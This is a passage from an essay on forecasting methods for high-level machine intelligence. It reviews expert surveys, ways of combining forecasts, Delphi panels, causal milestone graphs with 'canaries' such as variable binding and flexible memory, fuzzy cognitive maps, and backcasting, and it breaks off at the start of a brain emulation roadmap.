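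AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, explains that some participants received the question about HLMI and others the question about labour, so no individual necessarily gave contradictory answers. Because the questions were assigned at random, the two groups should have held much the same views on average, and the gap must come mostly from what they read. The people asked about labour had first predicted the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop staff and AI researchers, and had then tried to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such an occupation may well have led them to give later dates. Only the people asked about HLMI had read an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Grace and colleagues say that they do not know what accounts for the difference.

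The most likely explanation is that most AI researchers had no settled forecast and formed one when asked, partly based on how the question was asked. A third method, which gave a different answer, had respondents estimate how far their own area had progressed towards human-level performance since they joined it. Extrapolating from those estimates put human-level performance in the median area 19 years away.

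Changes between surveys are easier to trust than the dates themselves, because the questions' wording stayed the same. In 2022, Grace and colleagues found a 50% date of 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for the automation of labour. In the 2023 survey, those dates were 13 and 48 years earlier. Even the later of the two 2023 answers for HLMI, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. AI researchers clearly came to expect faster progress in those 14 months, which included the release of ChatGPT. Sarma and colleagues find that prediction markets and models based on computing power have moved in the same direction. But the consensus probably had a weak basis, since it shifted by 13 years in 14 months.

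The same caution applies to comparing surveys. LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work and allows a machine to cost five times as much as a person, so it is in most respects an easier target than HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it. LEAP's experts answered two and a half years later, after much progress, and still gave a later date. The panels differ, and LEAP's question also requires that a product be on the market and that most experts accept that it qualifies.

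LEAP asks about the experts' own future opinions because the panel's later verdict can stand in for the outcome where no official statistic will settle a question. Murphy and colleagues need an outcome to score forecasts against because they pay forecasters for accuracy. They use proper scoring rules, which are formulas under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they really think. For example, the penalty might be the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Someone who believes in a 70% chance then expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) and 0.30 for saying 100%.

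This device led to a misreported result in the first survey. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and predicted what share of the panel would choose each, in 2030, as the best match to reality. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the original paper presented as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. But reality can be closer to the rapid description than to the moderate one and still fall well short of it. Murphy and colleagues therefore reworded the result as the chance of a world "most closely mirroring" rapid progress, and *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's post announcing the panel, received the same correction.

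*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) raises a further objection, that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one panellist is sure that 2030 will be a borderline case in which 40% of the panel votes for rapid progress, while another sees a 40% chance that everyone will vote for it and a 60% chance that nobody will. Both enter 40%, but only the second has given rapid progress a 40% chance of winning. The objection seems right, and it matters for maps because scenarios usually combine several events, only some of which may happen. Asking about each event separately is safer. The eighth survey's question about AGI is better in this respect because it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

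### Training people and collecting their answers

AI experts may have little practice in stating probabilities. Grace and colleagues discarded 555 answers from 206 respondents who gave a lower probability for a longer period, for example a 40% chance of something happening within ten years but a 30% chance within twenty. Other respondents entered a calendar year instead of a number of years.

Training can be thorough or light. Moore, Swift and colleagues gave a training module on probability to forecasters in a geopolitical tournament, who answered questions such as whether six-nation talks with North Korea would resume in 2011. For a busy researcher, a short practice question and a form that rejects impossible answers would catch the most common mistakes. Grace and colleagues tested new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students before sending them to thousands of people. Such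 interviews show whether mistakes come from the respondents or from the question.

LEAP provides background on each question and, where it can, a historical baseline. This helps people who don't know the current situation, but their forecasts may then stay too close to the baseline. When LEAP asked what share of American working hours generative AI would assist in 2030, the form listed the current level as 2%. A later version of the source implied about 4.1%. The median forecast was 18%, and nobody can tell how much higher it would have been with the newer figure.

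For a yes-or-no event, a single probability is enough. For a quantity, LEAP usually asks experts for the values that the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. Giving three values takes more effort than giving a single best guess, but it shows how uncertain the expert is.

### Combining the answers

Suppose five experts put the probability of HLMI by 2035 at 5%, 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. The mean of their answers is 195 / 5 = 39%, and the median, the middle answer, is 30%.

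A third option is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 5% becomes 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053. The five odds are 0.053, 0.111, 0.429, 1.5 and 9. Their product is 0.0338, and the fifth root of that is 0.508. Converting this back to a probability gives 0.508 / 1.508 = 34%.

All three numbers are defensible summaries here. They behave differently when one expert has a change of mind.

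| The five answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 10%, 30%, 60%, 90% | 39% | 30% | 34% |
| 5%, 10%, 30%, 60%, **99%** | 41% | 30% | 45% |
| **0.1%**, 10%, 30%, 60%, 90% | 38% | 30% | 19% |
| 5%, 10%, **60%**, 60%, 90% | 45% | 60% | 39% |

The geometric mean of odds suits experts who choose extreme numbers carefully, because it rightly treats the step from 90% to 99% as a large change in confidence. It is misleading when an expert writes 99% to mean "very likely". A single answer of 0% would make the result zero, whatever the other four experts said.

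The median is robust to careless extreme answers, but it misleads when the panel is split into two camps. In the last row of the table, the median doubles because the one person in the middle joined the optimists.

The mean is the natural choice for someone who thinks one of the five experts is right and has no idea which. However, a few confident people can keep it well above zero even when nearly everyone else considers the event impossible.

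The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds can't combine separate evidence from different experts. If two experts both began at 50%, and each then found a different, independent reason to move to 80%, each expert's odds rose from 1 to 4. Someone who knew both reasons would have odds of 4 × 4 = 16, or a probability of 94%, but all three methods give 80%.

The evidence for more elaborate ways of combining forecasts is modestly encouraging. In *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) tested a range of methods on three datasets and found that most did better than a simple average or median, although most were very similar to one another. Murphy and colleagues cite work in which the plain median performs quite well. Many methods can also give extra weight to people who have been accurate before. For HLMI, that would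 mean trusting someone's view of 2050 because of their record on questions about this year, which is reasonable but untested.

When experts give dates instead of probabilities, a few very late answers can distort the mean. Müller and Bostrom let respondents choose any year up to 5000. Their median for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040, but late answers pulled the mean to 2081. Both figures exclude respondents who answered "never", who made up 4% at the 50% level and 16.5% at the 90% level. Grace and colleagues included such people by entering their answer as 100 million years. They then fitted a smooth curve of rising probability to each person's three answers, averaged the curves year by year, and found when the average reached 50%. A sceptic's curve stays near zero and lowers the average only a little, so this method counts sceptics' views without letting one extreme date distort the result.

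The probabilities of competing routes on a map have to add up to 100%, but the medians of experts' estimates often don't. Suppose three experts divide their probability among scaling, a missing ingredient and everything else as 70/20/10, 20/70/10 and 20/10/70. The medians are 20%, 20% and 10%, which add up to only 50%. The means are 37%, 33% and 30%, which add up to 100%. For this reason, Murphy and colleagues report means for their scenario questions.

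The other difficulty arises when probabilities depend on one another, as they did in Anna's plan for a café. Anna and her brother both gave a 60% chance of opening by summer. If a friend averages their answers branch by branch, the result is a 40% chance of getting the loan, a 60% chance of opening with it and a 47.5% chance of opening without it. The overall chance of opening is then 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.475 = 52.5%, even though both of them said 60%. The friend should average whole paths instead. Anna gives 48% to getting the loan and opening, and her brother gives 8%, for an average of 28%. They give 12% and 52% to opening without the loan, for an average of 32%. The two averages add up to 60%. People who combine several experts' maps should therefore have each expert complete a whole map before averaging the path probabilities.

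### Reporting the spread

A combined number hides both how much the experts disagreed and how unsure each of them was. On LEAP's question about working hours, the experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their best guesses running from 9% to 30%. The typical expert was also unsure, giving a personal range of 9% to 28%. To account for both disagreement and uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues turned each expert's answers into a full distribution and pooled the results. The middle half of the pooled distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%.

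The variance of a pooled distribution, a measure of how widely it spreads, splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' central forecasts

On working hours, 53% of the variance came from individual experts' own uncertainty and 47% from disagreement between experts. Across all such questions in the first three surveys, the shares were 49% and 51%. A survey that collected only best guesses would have missed about half of the variation.

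The experts sometimes disagreed very widely. When asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of them gave a probability above 81% and another quarter gave one below 30%. The median was 60%.

A confidence interval around a survey's average measures how precisely the survey estimates that average, not how much respondents agree. Grace and colleagues had a much narrower interval in 2023 than in 2022, although their respondents were no closer to agreeing. The researchers point out that the narrowing came from the larger sample.

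### Letting experts answer one another

So far each expert has answered alone. If they sat around a table they could correct one another's mistakes, but the most senior or most talkative person might carry the room. The Delphi method tries to get the corrections without the pressure. It works as follows:

1. The organisers recruit a panel and send everyone the same questions.
2. Each expert answers anonymously, with a rating or a probability and the reasons for it.
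3. The organisers return the group's answers and reasons to everyone, without names.
4. Each expert reads them and either revises the earlier answer or keeps it.
5. The organisers repeat the last two steps for a set number of rounds, or until answers stop moving, then report the final answers and whatever disagreement remains.

Organisers can now do this with hundreds of people. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds with 272 experts from many countries in late 2025. The experts rated 24 risks of harm from AI over the next five years, and the study contains no forecast of when HLMI will arrive. They estimated that if organisations carry on as they are, 18 of the risks each have at least a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Dangerous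 capabilities in AI systems had the highest estimate, at 21.5%.

Experts relied only on their own knowledge in the first round, but afterwards they could also see other people's ratings and arguments. Saeri and colleagues expected that experts who differed only because they had misread a definition could then correct their ratings, so any remaining disagreement would more likely be real. One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems themselves, but the severity scale was built around harm to people and institutions. Several experts explained in their written comments that their ratings of this risk reflected confusion over how to apply the scale, and Saeri and colleagues left the risk out of their main chart.

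Comments cannot fix every problem. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have rated the same risk with different events in mind, and a million deaths is very different from a loss of $100 billion. Convergence between rounds isn't a sign of accuracy either, since people can also talk one another into a shared mistake. Organisers should publish the spread of ratings in every round and the reasons people gave for changing theirs.

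A Delphi's most useful contribution to a map may be a better question. The five experts described earlier gave HLMI by 2035 a chance of between 5% and 90%. In the comments, the expert who answered 90% explains that she counts systems that do only desk work as HLMI, while the expert who answered 5% also requires robots that can wire a house. The organisers split the question in two. In the next round, the answers range from 40% to 90% for desk work and from 5% to 35% for all work. The original mean of 39% combined answers to two different questions, and the map now has two milestones instead of one.

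### Getting from dates to reasons

The most serious objection to using surveys to map paths to high-level machine intelligence is that they collect dates without reasons. We cannot tell from the 2047 figure from Grace and colleagues how many respondents had each route in mind. Better sampling or averaging would not fix this, because the survey did not record which route each respondent had in mind.

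LEAP partly meets the objection by asking for a written explanation with each forecast and awarding prizes for the best ones. In the first three surveys, the experts and superforecasters wrote more than 600,000 words. Explanations matter even where forecasts agree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expects people with up to a year's experience to remain about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies through 2040. Some panellists attributed the low share to AI. Someone who expected the same 7% because of a weak economy would be describing a different future, and would revise the forecast in response to different news.

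Surveying the same people again shows how individuals' views change, which a fresh sample cannot show. In its first and eighth surveys, LEAP had panellists rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so new recruits cannot explain the change. 74% of participants stayed within a point of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. Interviewers could ask the 15% what led them to raise their forecasts.

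Some of LEAP's questions also come close to asking about routes directly. In the second survey, panellists predicted how many of them would still regard each item on a list of cognitive limitations as serious in 2030. The eighth survey asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. Unlike a forecast date such as 2050, the answers can be placed on a map of possible paths.

The experts' written explanations averaged 92 words, which is enough to name a bottleneck but not to say what would follow from removing it. People may also choose a number by feel and justify it afterwards. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers need to know whether experts differ over facts, theories or values, and a paragraph explaining a forecast often won't show which. An interviewer can ask follow-up questions. Researchers have used interviews to find out which limits of current methods depend on one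 another, and to build trees of questions whose answers would change an expert's mind. Interviews are slow, and they reach dozens of people where a survey reaches thousands. A project with money for both should probably start with interviews, because a survey can only collect estimates for milestones its designers have already thought of.

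## Drawing a causal graph of milestones

A round of interviews produces a long list of things that AI systems cannot yet do. To turn the list into a map, someone has to work out which items depend on which others. In 2021, Cremer and Whittlestone proposed a method for this that produces a causal graph, which joins milestones with arrows, as in Anna's plan for a café.

Cremer and Whittlestone wanted to find "canaries", milestones that give early warning because many later ones depend on them. The name comes from the birds that miners used to detect bad air. The researchers expect such milestones to exist because abilities tend to arrive in sequence. For example, a musical protolanguage may have made grammar possible in human evolution. In AI, a few techniques for training many-layered networks arguably led to unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition.

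Researchers in other fields had drawn such graphs for decades. Gruetzemacher and Paradice trace them to Robert Axelrod, who in the 1970s drew people's beliefs as directed graphs and called the graphs cognitive maps, a term from psychology. Scenario planners usually call them causal maps, but the older name makes it clearer that the arrows record what somebody believes, which may be wrong.

### The three steps

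The first step is to collect milestones from experts in several disciplines. The organisers ask machine learning researchers where the methods they use every day fail, and ask psychologists which human abilities they see missing from machines. They then turn each limitation into a milestone. For example, "networks forget old tasks when they learn new ones" becomes "a system can keep learning without forgetting". Cremer and Whittlestone advise against asking machine learning researchers for the milestones directly, because nobody has built HLMI and the researchers' expertise does not cover how to get there.

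This gets better answers, but to a slightly different question. Some routes to HLMI may not require fixing a given limit of present methods, and experts can only name the limits they have noticed.

In the second step, the experts draw arrows between the milestones. They can each draw a graph and then merge them with the help of a mediator, or draw one together and vote where they can't agree. In an earlier version of the method, from Cremer and Whittlestone's *Canaries in Technology Mines*, small groups of specialists from different fields draw separate graphs. The organisers keep what the graphs have in common and put the rest to discussion and a vote.

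The third step is to pick out the canaries. One kind is a milestone with many outgoing arrows, and another is a bottleneck, a milestone that blocks the only way forward. Cremer and Whittlestone let the experts decide how many arrows count as many, but suggest a low threshold because it is better to waste some effort watching a false canary than to miss a real one.

### A graph with five milestones

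Suppose a small panel draws a graph of five invented milestones:

- **Memory:** a system stores what it learns from its work and finds it again when it is useful.
- **Revision:** it corrects what it has stored when the facts change.
- **Planning:** it carries out projects that last for months.
- **Job learning:** it gets steadily better at a particular job, as a new employee does.
- **HLMI:** the endpoint, as defined earlier.

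The panel agrees on five arrows.

| Milestone | Arrows to | Outgoing arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Revision, job learning | 2 |
| Revision | Job learning | 1 |
| Planning | Job learning | 1 |
| Job learning | HLMI | 1 |
| HLMI | None | 0 |

Memory has the most outgoing arrows, so it is the canary by that count. To find a bottleneck, the panel lists every path to HLMI:

- Memory → job learning → HLMI
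- Memory → revision → job learning → HLMI
- Planning → job learning → HLMI

Job learning is on all three paths. It is therefore a bottleneck, even though it has only one outgoing arrow.

Then one panellist points out that a system might do a job well without ever getting better at it, if it plans well and looks up the instructions each time. The panel adds an arrow from planning straight to HLMI. The new path avoids job learning, so no milestone is on all four paths and the graph no longer has a bottleneck. Planning now has two outgoing arrows, the same number as memory.

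Nobody ran an experiment or built anything between the two drawings. A panel can correctly identify a bottleneck only if it has thought of every route, but forgetting an arrow changes a milestone's count of outgoing arrows by only one. It is therefore safer to rely on the counts when the routes are poorly understood, as they are for HLMI.

### The canaries for HLMI

To try out the method, Cremer and Whittlestone used Cremer's interviews with 25 experts from 2019 and early 2020. According to their earlier paper, nine worked in machine learning and five in other AI-related areas of computer science. The other eleven came from philosophy, psychology, mathematics, neuroscience, animal cognition and engineering. Cremer asked what they thought deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, would never be able to do, and whether they saw limits that others seemed to miss.

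Cremer and Whittlestone used the answers to list 34 milestones, including grammar, common sense and conscious perception. They drew the arrows between the milestones themselves, without a panel, and they call the graph "far from definitive". They used it to identify three candidate canaries, or early warning signs.

| Canary | What it means | What it should help to unlock |
|---|---|---|
| Representations that allow variable binding | Breaking an input into separate parts and attaching symbols or values to them | Grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation, flexible memory |
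| Flexible memory | Storing knowledge so that a system can retrieve, reuse and update it | Continual learning, learning from changing data, reinterpreting old data, planning with delayed rewards, analogical reasoning |
| Positing unobservables | Using concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention | Reasoning about causes |

The 2020 version used the same interviews but had only the first two canaries, so the choice of canaries evidently depended a good deal on the judgement of the two people who drew the graph.

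### Variable binding

Variable binding lets a reader who sees "box A contains an apple, box B contains a banana" answer a question about box B. According to Cremer and Whittlestone's graph, progress on binding should have come before progress in grammar and mathematics and been an early warning of it.

Language models acquired both without any advance that observers recognised as the arrival of variable binding. On the test of ten cognitive areas mentioned earlier, from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 already scored 4 out of 10 in mathematics and 6 out of 10 in reading and writing. GPT-5 got full marks in each.

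The models do bind variables, but researchers had to look inside them to find out how. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 450,000 short programs. A program might set k to 2, j to k and w to j, with irrelevant lines mixed in, and the network had to give the value of w. It had no built-in mechanism for binding.

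At first the network guessed numbers and was right about 12% of the time. It then learned to favour numbers from the program's first two lines, which raised its accuracy to 56%. Its accuracy later jumped again, eventually exceeding 99.9% on new programs. To find out how the network did this, Wu and colleagues replaced parts of its internal activity with its activity on a copy of the program that contained a different number. They checked which replacements changed the answer and found that the network had learned to use its internal state as a memory with addresses, and to follow the chain from one variable to the next.

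Researchers have also found binding in language models. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a common finding that models match things to their properties by order, so that the second box goes with the second fruit. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) identifies two signals besides position. In the same paper, blocking the flow of information in the layers that carried the binding reduced the model's accuracy from 98% to 37%.

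The arrows out of variable binding may therefore have been right. Models that handle grammar and mathematics do seem to bind variables, and the blocking experiment suggests that they need to, at least for questions about which thing has which property. But the canary gave no warning, because the ability formed during ordinary training and nobody announced it. The transformer, which dates from 2017, may have been the advance to recognise as a warning sign, but experts were still naming variable binding as a missing ability at least two years later.

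The 56% stage also shows that a later ability can improve before the milestone it supposedly depends on. The network answered more than half of the programs correctly by using a shortcut instead of following the chains. Someone watching only its score could easily have credited the improvement to binding.

### Flexible memory

Flexible memory has been a much better milestone to watch. On the same test, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage. This part of the test covers tasks such as learning a procedure and carrying it out later when given its name, or applying a user's correction in later sessions without a reminder.

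Work from 2026 still treats this as a major gap. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts memory first among the technical limits of AI agents. A language model retains nothing between calls, so developers resend the interaction history with each request, but the model can take in only a limited amount of text. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, accept that continual learning is a primary bottleneck on the way to AGI. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports more optimism at Anthropic, where the chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the problem "not as difficult as it seems" and the researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In August 2026, Hou and colleagues still thought that AGI was a considerable distance away, and that longer inputs, larger memories and more stored skills would not be enough to reach it.

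The arrows out of flexible memory have held up less well than the canary itself. Cremer and Whittlestone reasoned that an agent needs to store and update memories of past actions to plan when rewards are long delayed, and that analogies require retrieving earlier observations. But models with almost no lasting memory have proved research-level theorems and completed software tasks that take a skilled person hours. This is possible partly because a single session can hold a lot of text, and partly because developers attach notes and databases to the model. Hou and colleagues see this as a shift from learning inside the network to learning in the whole system around it. Whether a model with these additions has "flexible memory" depends on how strictly one reads the definition.

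The arrow to continual learning is more secure, but mainly because a system that learns continually must, by definition, store and revise what it learns. Adding a memory has not been enough. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents improve with experience on a series of related tasks. Agents with dedicated memory systems did worse than agents that kept the earlier material in their input. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes an experiment in which the facts changed after an agent had recorded them. An agent that only added new notes to old ones scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. This fits Cremer and Whittlestone's emphasis on updating. An observer who counted any large, searchable memory as the canary would therefore have raised a false alarm.

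### Positing unobservables

The third canary is the hardest to check. Hendrycks and colleagues test theory of mind (working out what other people believe and want) as one of five parts of on-the-spot reasoning. GPT-4 scored 0 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning as a whole, and GPT-5 scored 7. Since this score also covers deduction, planning and other skills, we cannot tell from it when models began to reason about hidden intentions, or whether they did so before they could reason about causes.

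The definition also suits a machine that learns from images. An intention isn't visible in a picture, so a vision system would have to infer it. The words "wants", "believes" and "seven" appear throughout a language model's training text. The model may still have to learn what they mean, but people have already named the things that a vision system would have to infer. This milestone may therefore have been a much smaller obstacle on the route developers took than on one that began with vision.

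### Borrowing the order from human minds

Cremer and Whittlestone recommended including developmental psychologists and specialists in animal cognition on the panel, partly because they know the order in which abilities develop in humans and other animals. The Knoxville group had made a similar assumption when it based its grid on children's cognitive development.

GPT-5's scores are a problem for both. A child who couldn't form new long-term memories could never master mathematics, but a language model can do so without that ability because its developers put the knowledge into its parameters during training. The dependence in people comes from how they learn mathematics, not from mathematics itself.

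Some researchers still argue by analogy with the human mind. *Position* (2026) compares how language models learn with implicit memory, which underlies people's habits and skills. It concludes that long-term planning and symbolic reasoning cannot arise from such learning alone, and that AGI needs something like the explicit memory that depends on the brain's hippocampus. The claim about symbolic reasoning looks too strong. Wu and colleagues' network learned a basic symbolic operation through ordinary training, although only in very simple programs, and much larger models now prove theorems. The claim about planning over months or years is more plausible, and nothing above refutes it.

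Psychologists can still suggest good candidates for a graph, such as flexible memory. But a panel should write the grounds for each arrow beside it, because "children need this first", "the definition requires it" and "models got worse when researchers removed it" are very different kinds of evidence. The panel should give little weight to an arrow supported only by the first kind until someone tests it on a machine.

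### Putting weights on the arrows

Counting arrows treats strong and slight dependences as equal. A fuzzy cognitive map weights each arrow by the strength of the dependence and gives each node a level between 0 and 1 for how far the milestone is "present". Cremer and Whittlestone recommended this kind of map but left the arrows on their own graph unweighted, because their milestones were too abstract for precise weights to mean much.

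A common rule for updating the levels is

A<sub>i</sub>(t + 1) = f( Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>ji</sub> × A<sub>j</sub>(t) )

Here A<sub>i</sub>(t) is the level of node i at step t, and w<sub>ji</sub> is the weight of the arrow from node j to node i. To find a node's next level, the user multiplies the current level of each node that points to it by the weight of the connecting arrow, adds up the products, and applies the function f, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. The simplest f changes the sum only if it falls outside that range. Nodes with no incoming arrows stay at the level the user sets.

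Suppose the panel returns to its five milestones, including the added arrow from planning to HLMI, and chooses these weights:

| Arrow | Weight |
|---|---|
| Memory → revision | 0.8 |
| Memory → job learning | 0.3 |
| Revision → job learning | 0.5 |
| Planning → job learning | 0.2 |
| Job learning → HLMI | 0.6 |
| Planning → HLMI | 0.4 |

The panel sets memory at 0.2 and planning at 0.5. The other levels settle at 0.16 for revision, 0.24 for job learning and 0.34 for HLMI. The panel then raises memory to 1 to see what would happen if somebody solved it.

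| Milestone | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Planning | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Revision | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Job learning | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| HLMI | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.68 |

In step 1, job learning becomes 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.48. This calculation still uses the old level of revision, so the full effect of better memory appears only in step 2. HLMI reaches 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68 in step 3, and nothing changes after that.

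The value of 0.68 is not a 68% chance of HLMI, and the three steps do not represent three years. The value also depends heavily on the choice of f. Many users prefer a smooth S-shaped curve, f(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>). With that curve and the same weights, solving memory raises the HLMI value only from 0.64 to 0.65, even though the panel's beliefs about AI have not changed.

The map is more useful for comparing milestones under one fixed rule. With these weights and the simple version of f, raising memory by 0.1 eventually raises HLMI by 0.042, while raising planning by 0.1 raises it by 0.052, even though both milestones have the same number of outgoing arrows. Probably the best reason to do the arithmetic is that it helps panellists find disagreements about the weights. A panellist who finds this result absurd disagrees with one of the weights, and the panel can then discuss that weight.

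### Where the graphs go wrong

Vague milestones cause problems. Cremer and Whittlestone kept the experts' own terms, and they warn that several of their milestones may be the same thing. The wording also affects how many arrows leave each milestone. If the invented panel split revision into "revises facts" and "revises skills", memory would gain a third outgoing arrow and become the sole canary again, without any new evidence. A panel can reduce the problem by attaching a test to each milestone. "Flexible memory" might become "after a month in a job, the system follows corrections from the first week without a reminder, and stops following those that its manager has since withdrawn".

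Missing arrows are harder to fix, since a panel can't see what it has left out. Cremer and Whittlestone expect later research to reveal new connections and turn other nodes into canaries. It helps to ask how a system might manage without each milestone, as we did when we removed the bottleneck from the invented graph.

People also confuse "helpful" with "necessary". In Cremer and Whittlestone's graph, an arrow means only that progress on one milestone makes progress on another more likely. A milestone is a bottleneck only if a later one is impossible without it. Fuzzy cognitive maps can hide this difference. If the panel sets memory to 0 and planning to 1, the simple rule still gives HLMI a level of 0.52, because planning makes up for the missing memory. A panellist who believes memory is necessary would want a level of 0. Drawing the two kinds of arrow differently would reveal this disagreement,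 and the "necessary" arrows need a rule that doesn't let one milestone make up for another.

Finally, the arrows don't show how long each step might take. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that a canary gives useful warning only if the later milestones take some time to arrive, and that progress after a canary could be very rapid. They suggest adding timescales in future work. A panel could start by writing the shortest plausible delay beside each arrow. If job learning might follow memory within six months, and HLMI might follow job learning within three, the canary could give as little as nine months' notice. A government that needs two years to pass a law would have to begin before the canary arrived, so it would need to watch for an earlier milestone.

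## Working backward from the goal

Cremer and Whittlestone built their graph from the limits of present AI systems and worked toward HLMI. In backcasting, people instead start with a specified future, ask what must happen before it, and repeat the question until they reach the present.

Anna planned her café forward from the bank loan. Suppose she now pictures the morning of the opening and asks what must be in place the day before. Whether she sells coffee from a shop or a van, she will need a food hygiene certificate, which requires an inspection with six weeks' notice. The inspection lies on both of her paths, so it is a bottleneck. She had left it off her map because she started with the loan, which gave her no reason to think of inspectors.

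### A method from energy planning

Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass*, proposed backcasting for studying changes over the next 20 to 100 years, with national environmental and development problems in mind. He had already proposed it for energy policy in 1982, and in another paper that year he wrote about the biases built into forecasts of energy supply and demand.

Road planning shows why planners might want an alternative to forecasts. WikiEducator's *Backcasting explained* describes an agency that projects past growth, predicts 50% more traffic in ten years and builds roads to carry it. The new roads then help make the prediction come true. An agency that backcasts would instead set a goal, such as 20% less traffic, and choose policies to meet it.

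A guide from New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) recommends backcasting when people don't know how to reach a goal, or whether they can. It advises planners to first explore a range of possible futures in a separate exercise, because otherwise the future they wish for may be little more than an extension of today's world.

The backcasting literature mostly assumes that somebody wants the future it describes. People who map the paths to HLMI can use backcasting that way too, for example by writing a scenario in which things go well. But they can also suppose that HLMI exists in a given year and ask what must already have existed the year before. This question is purely technical, so its answer doesn't depend on whether anyone wants HLMI.

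A planner needs only one workable route to less traffic, but a forecaster who finds one workable route to HLMI still has an incomplete map, because HLMI could arrive by another. A planner's steps are also mostly things that somebody can decide to do, such as raising a tax, while a route to HLMI can depend on discoveries that nobody can simply decide to make, such as how a network could keep learning.

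### A chain from HLMI to late 2026

The technical version has four steps:

1. Specify the end state precisely enough that an observer could tell whether it had arrived.
2. Ask what must already be true shortly before it. If there are several independent answers, such as "either a loan or savings", draw a branch for each.
3. Ask the same question about each answer, and stop when the answer is already true today.
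4. Go back along the chain and mark every step that nobody knows how to take.

HLMI covers both manual and desk work, so the first question has one answer about robots and another about software, and both must be true. The invented chain below follows the software and assumes that developers reach HLMI by adding continual learning to current methods. The last column describes how developers could reach each row from the one below it.

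| Step back | What must already be true | How to get there |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | AI systems can do the tasks of human workers at least as well as they can | Unclear, since other abilities may be missing |
| 1 | A system can start an unfamiliar desk job and match an experienced employee within the time a new employee would need | Mostly known: give it work and correct its mistakes |
| 2 | A large model can learn from its work for months, without losing old skills or relying on outdated facts | Partly known: enlarge the method from step 3, which may stop working |
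| 3 | A method achieves this in a small model for a few weeks | **No known way** |
| 4 | Researchers have a cheap test that a system can pass only by learning from experience | Known: improve the tests that exist |
| 5 | Late 2026: developers freeze models' parameters after training and attach notes and databases | Already true |

The mark at step 3 is the most useful entry in the table. Developers have many candidate methods, but the dedicated memory systems described in the last section have not solved the problem. The problem with the top row is that nobody can list what a system would still lack after step 1, because nobody has had such a system to examine.

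The chain also shows how long some steps must take to confirm. If a new employee needs six months to learn a job, observers need about six months to confirm step 1, unless developers can build a simulated workplace that runs faster than a real one. The ability itself could exist from the first day of the trial, so the wait would delay only its confirmation.

Every "must" in the table holds only for this route. The panellist in the last section who added an arrow from planning straight to HLMI would object to step 1, since a system that looks up the instructions each time may never need to learn the job. If HLMI could be reached without the step in any row, the chain needs another branch.

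### The roadmap for copying a brain

The chain of requirements for whole brain emulation is far more detailed. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) combined an earlier paper with the results of a two-day workshop held in Oxford in May 2007. They started from a running copy of a human brain and asked what making one would require. The method suits this goal because the brain already exists and its parts can be counted, which is not true of HLMI in general.

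*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to reproduce what a system does, while an emulation must do so through the same internal causes. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

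Sandberg and Bostrom list several standards of success for an emulation. It could show the full range of human behaviour and learning, retain the memories and skills of one particular person, be conscious, or count as the same person as the original. An emulation that met only the first standard could learn a job as people do, so a map of routes to HLMI can leave out the others.

The roadmap divides the work into three capabilities, and divides each again.

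- **Scanning** means preparing a brain, cutting it into pieces that a microscope can handle, and imaging all of it in enough detail.
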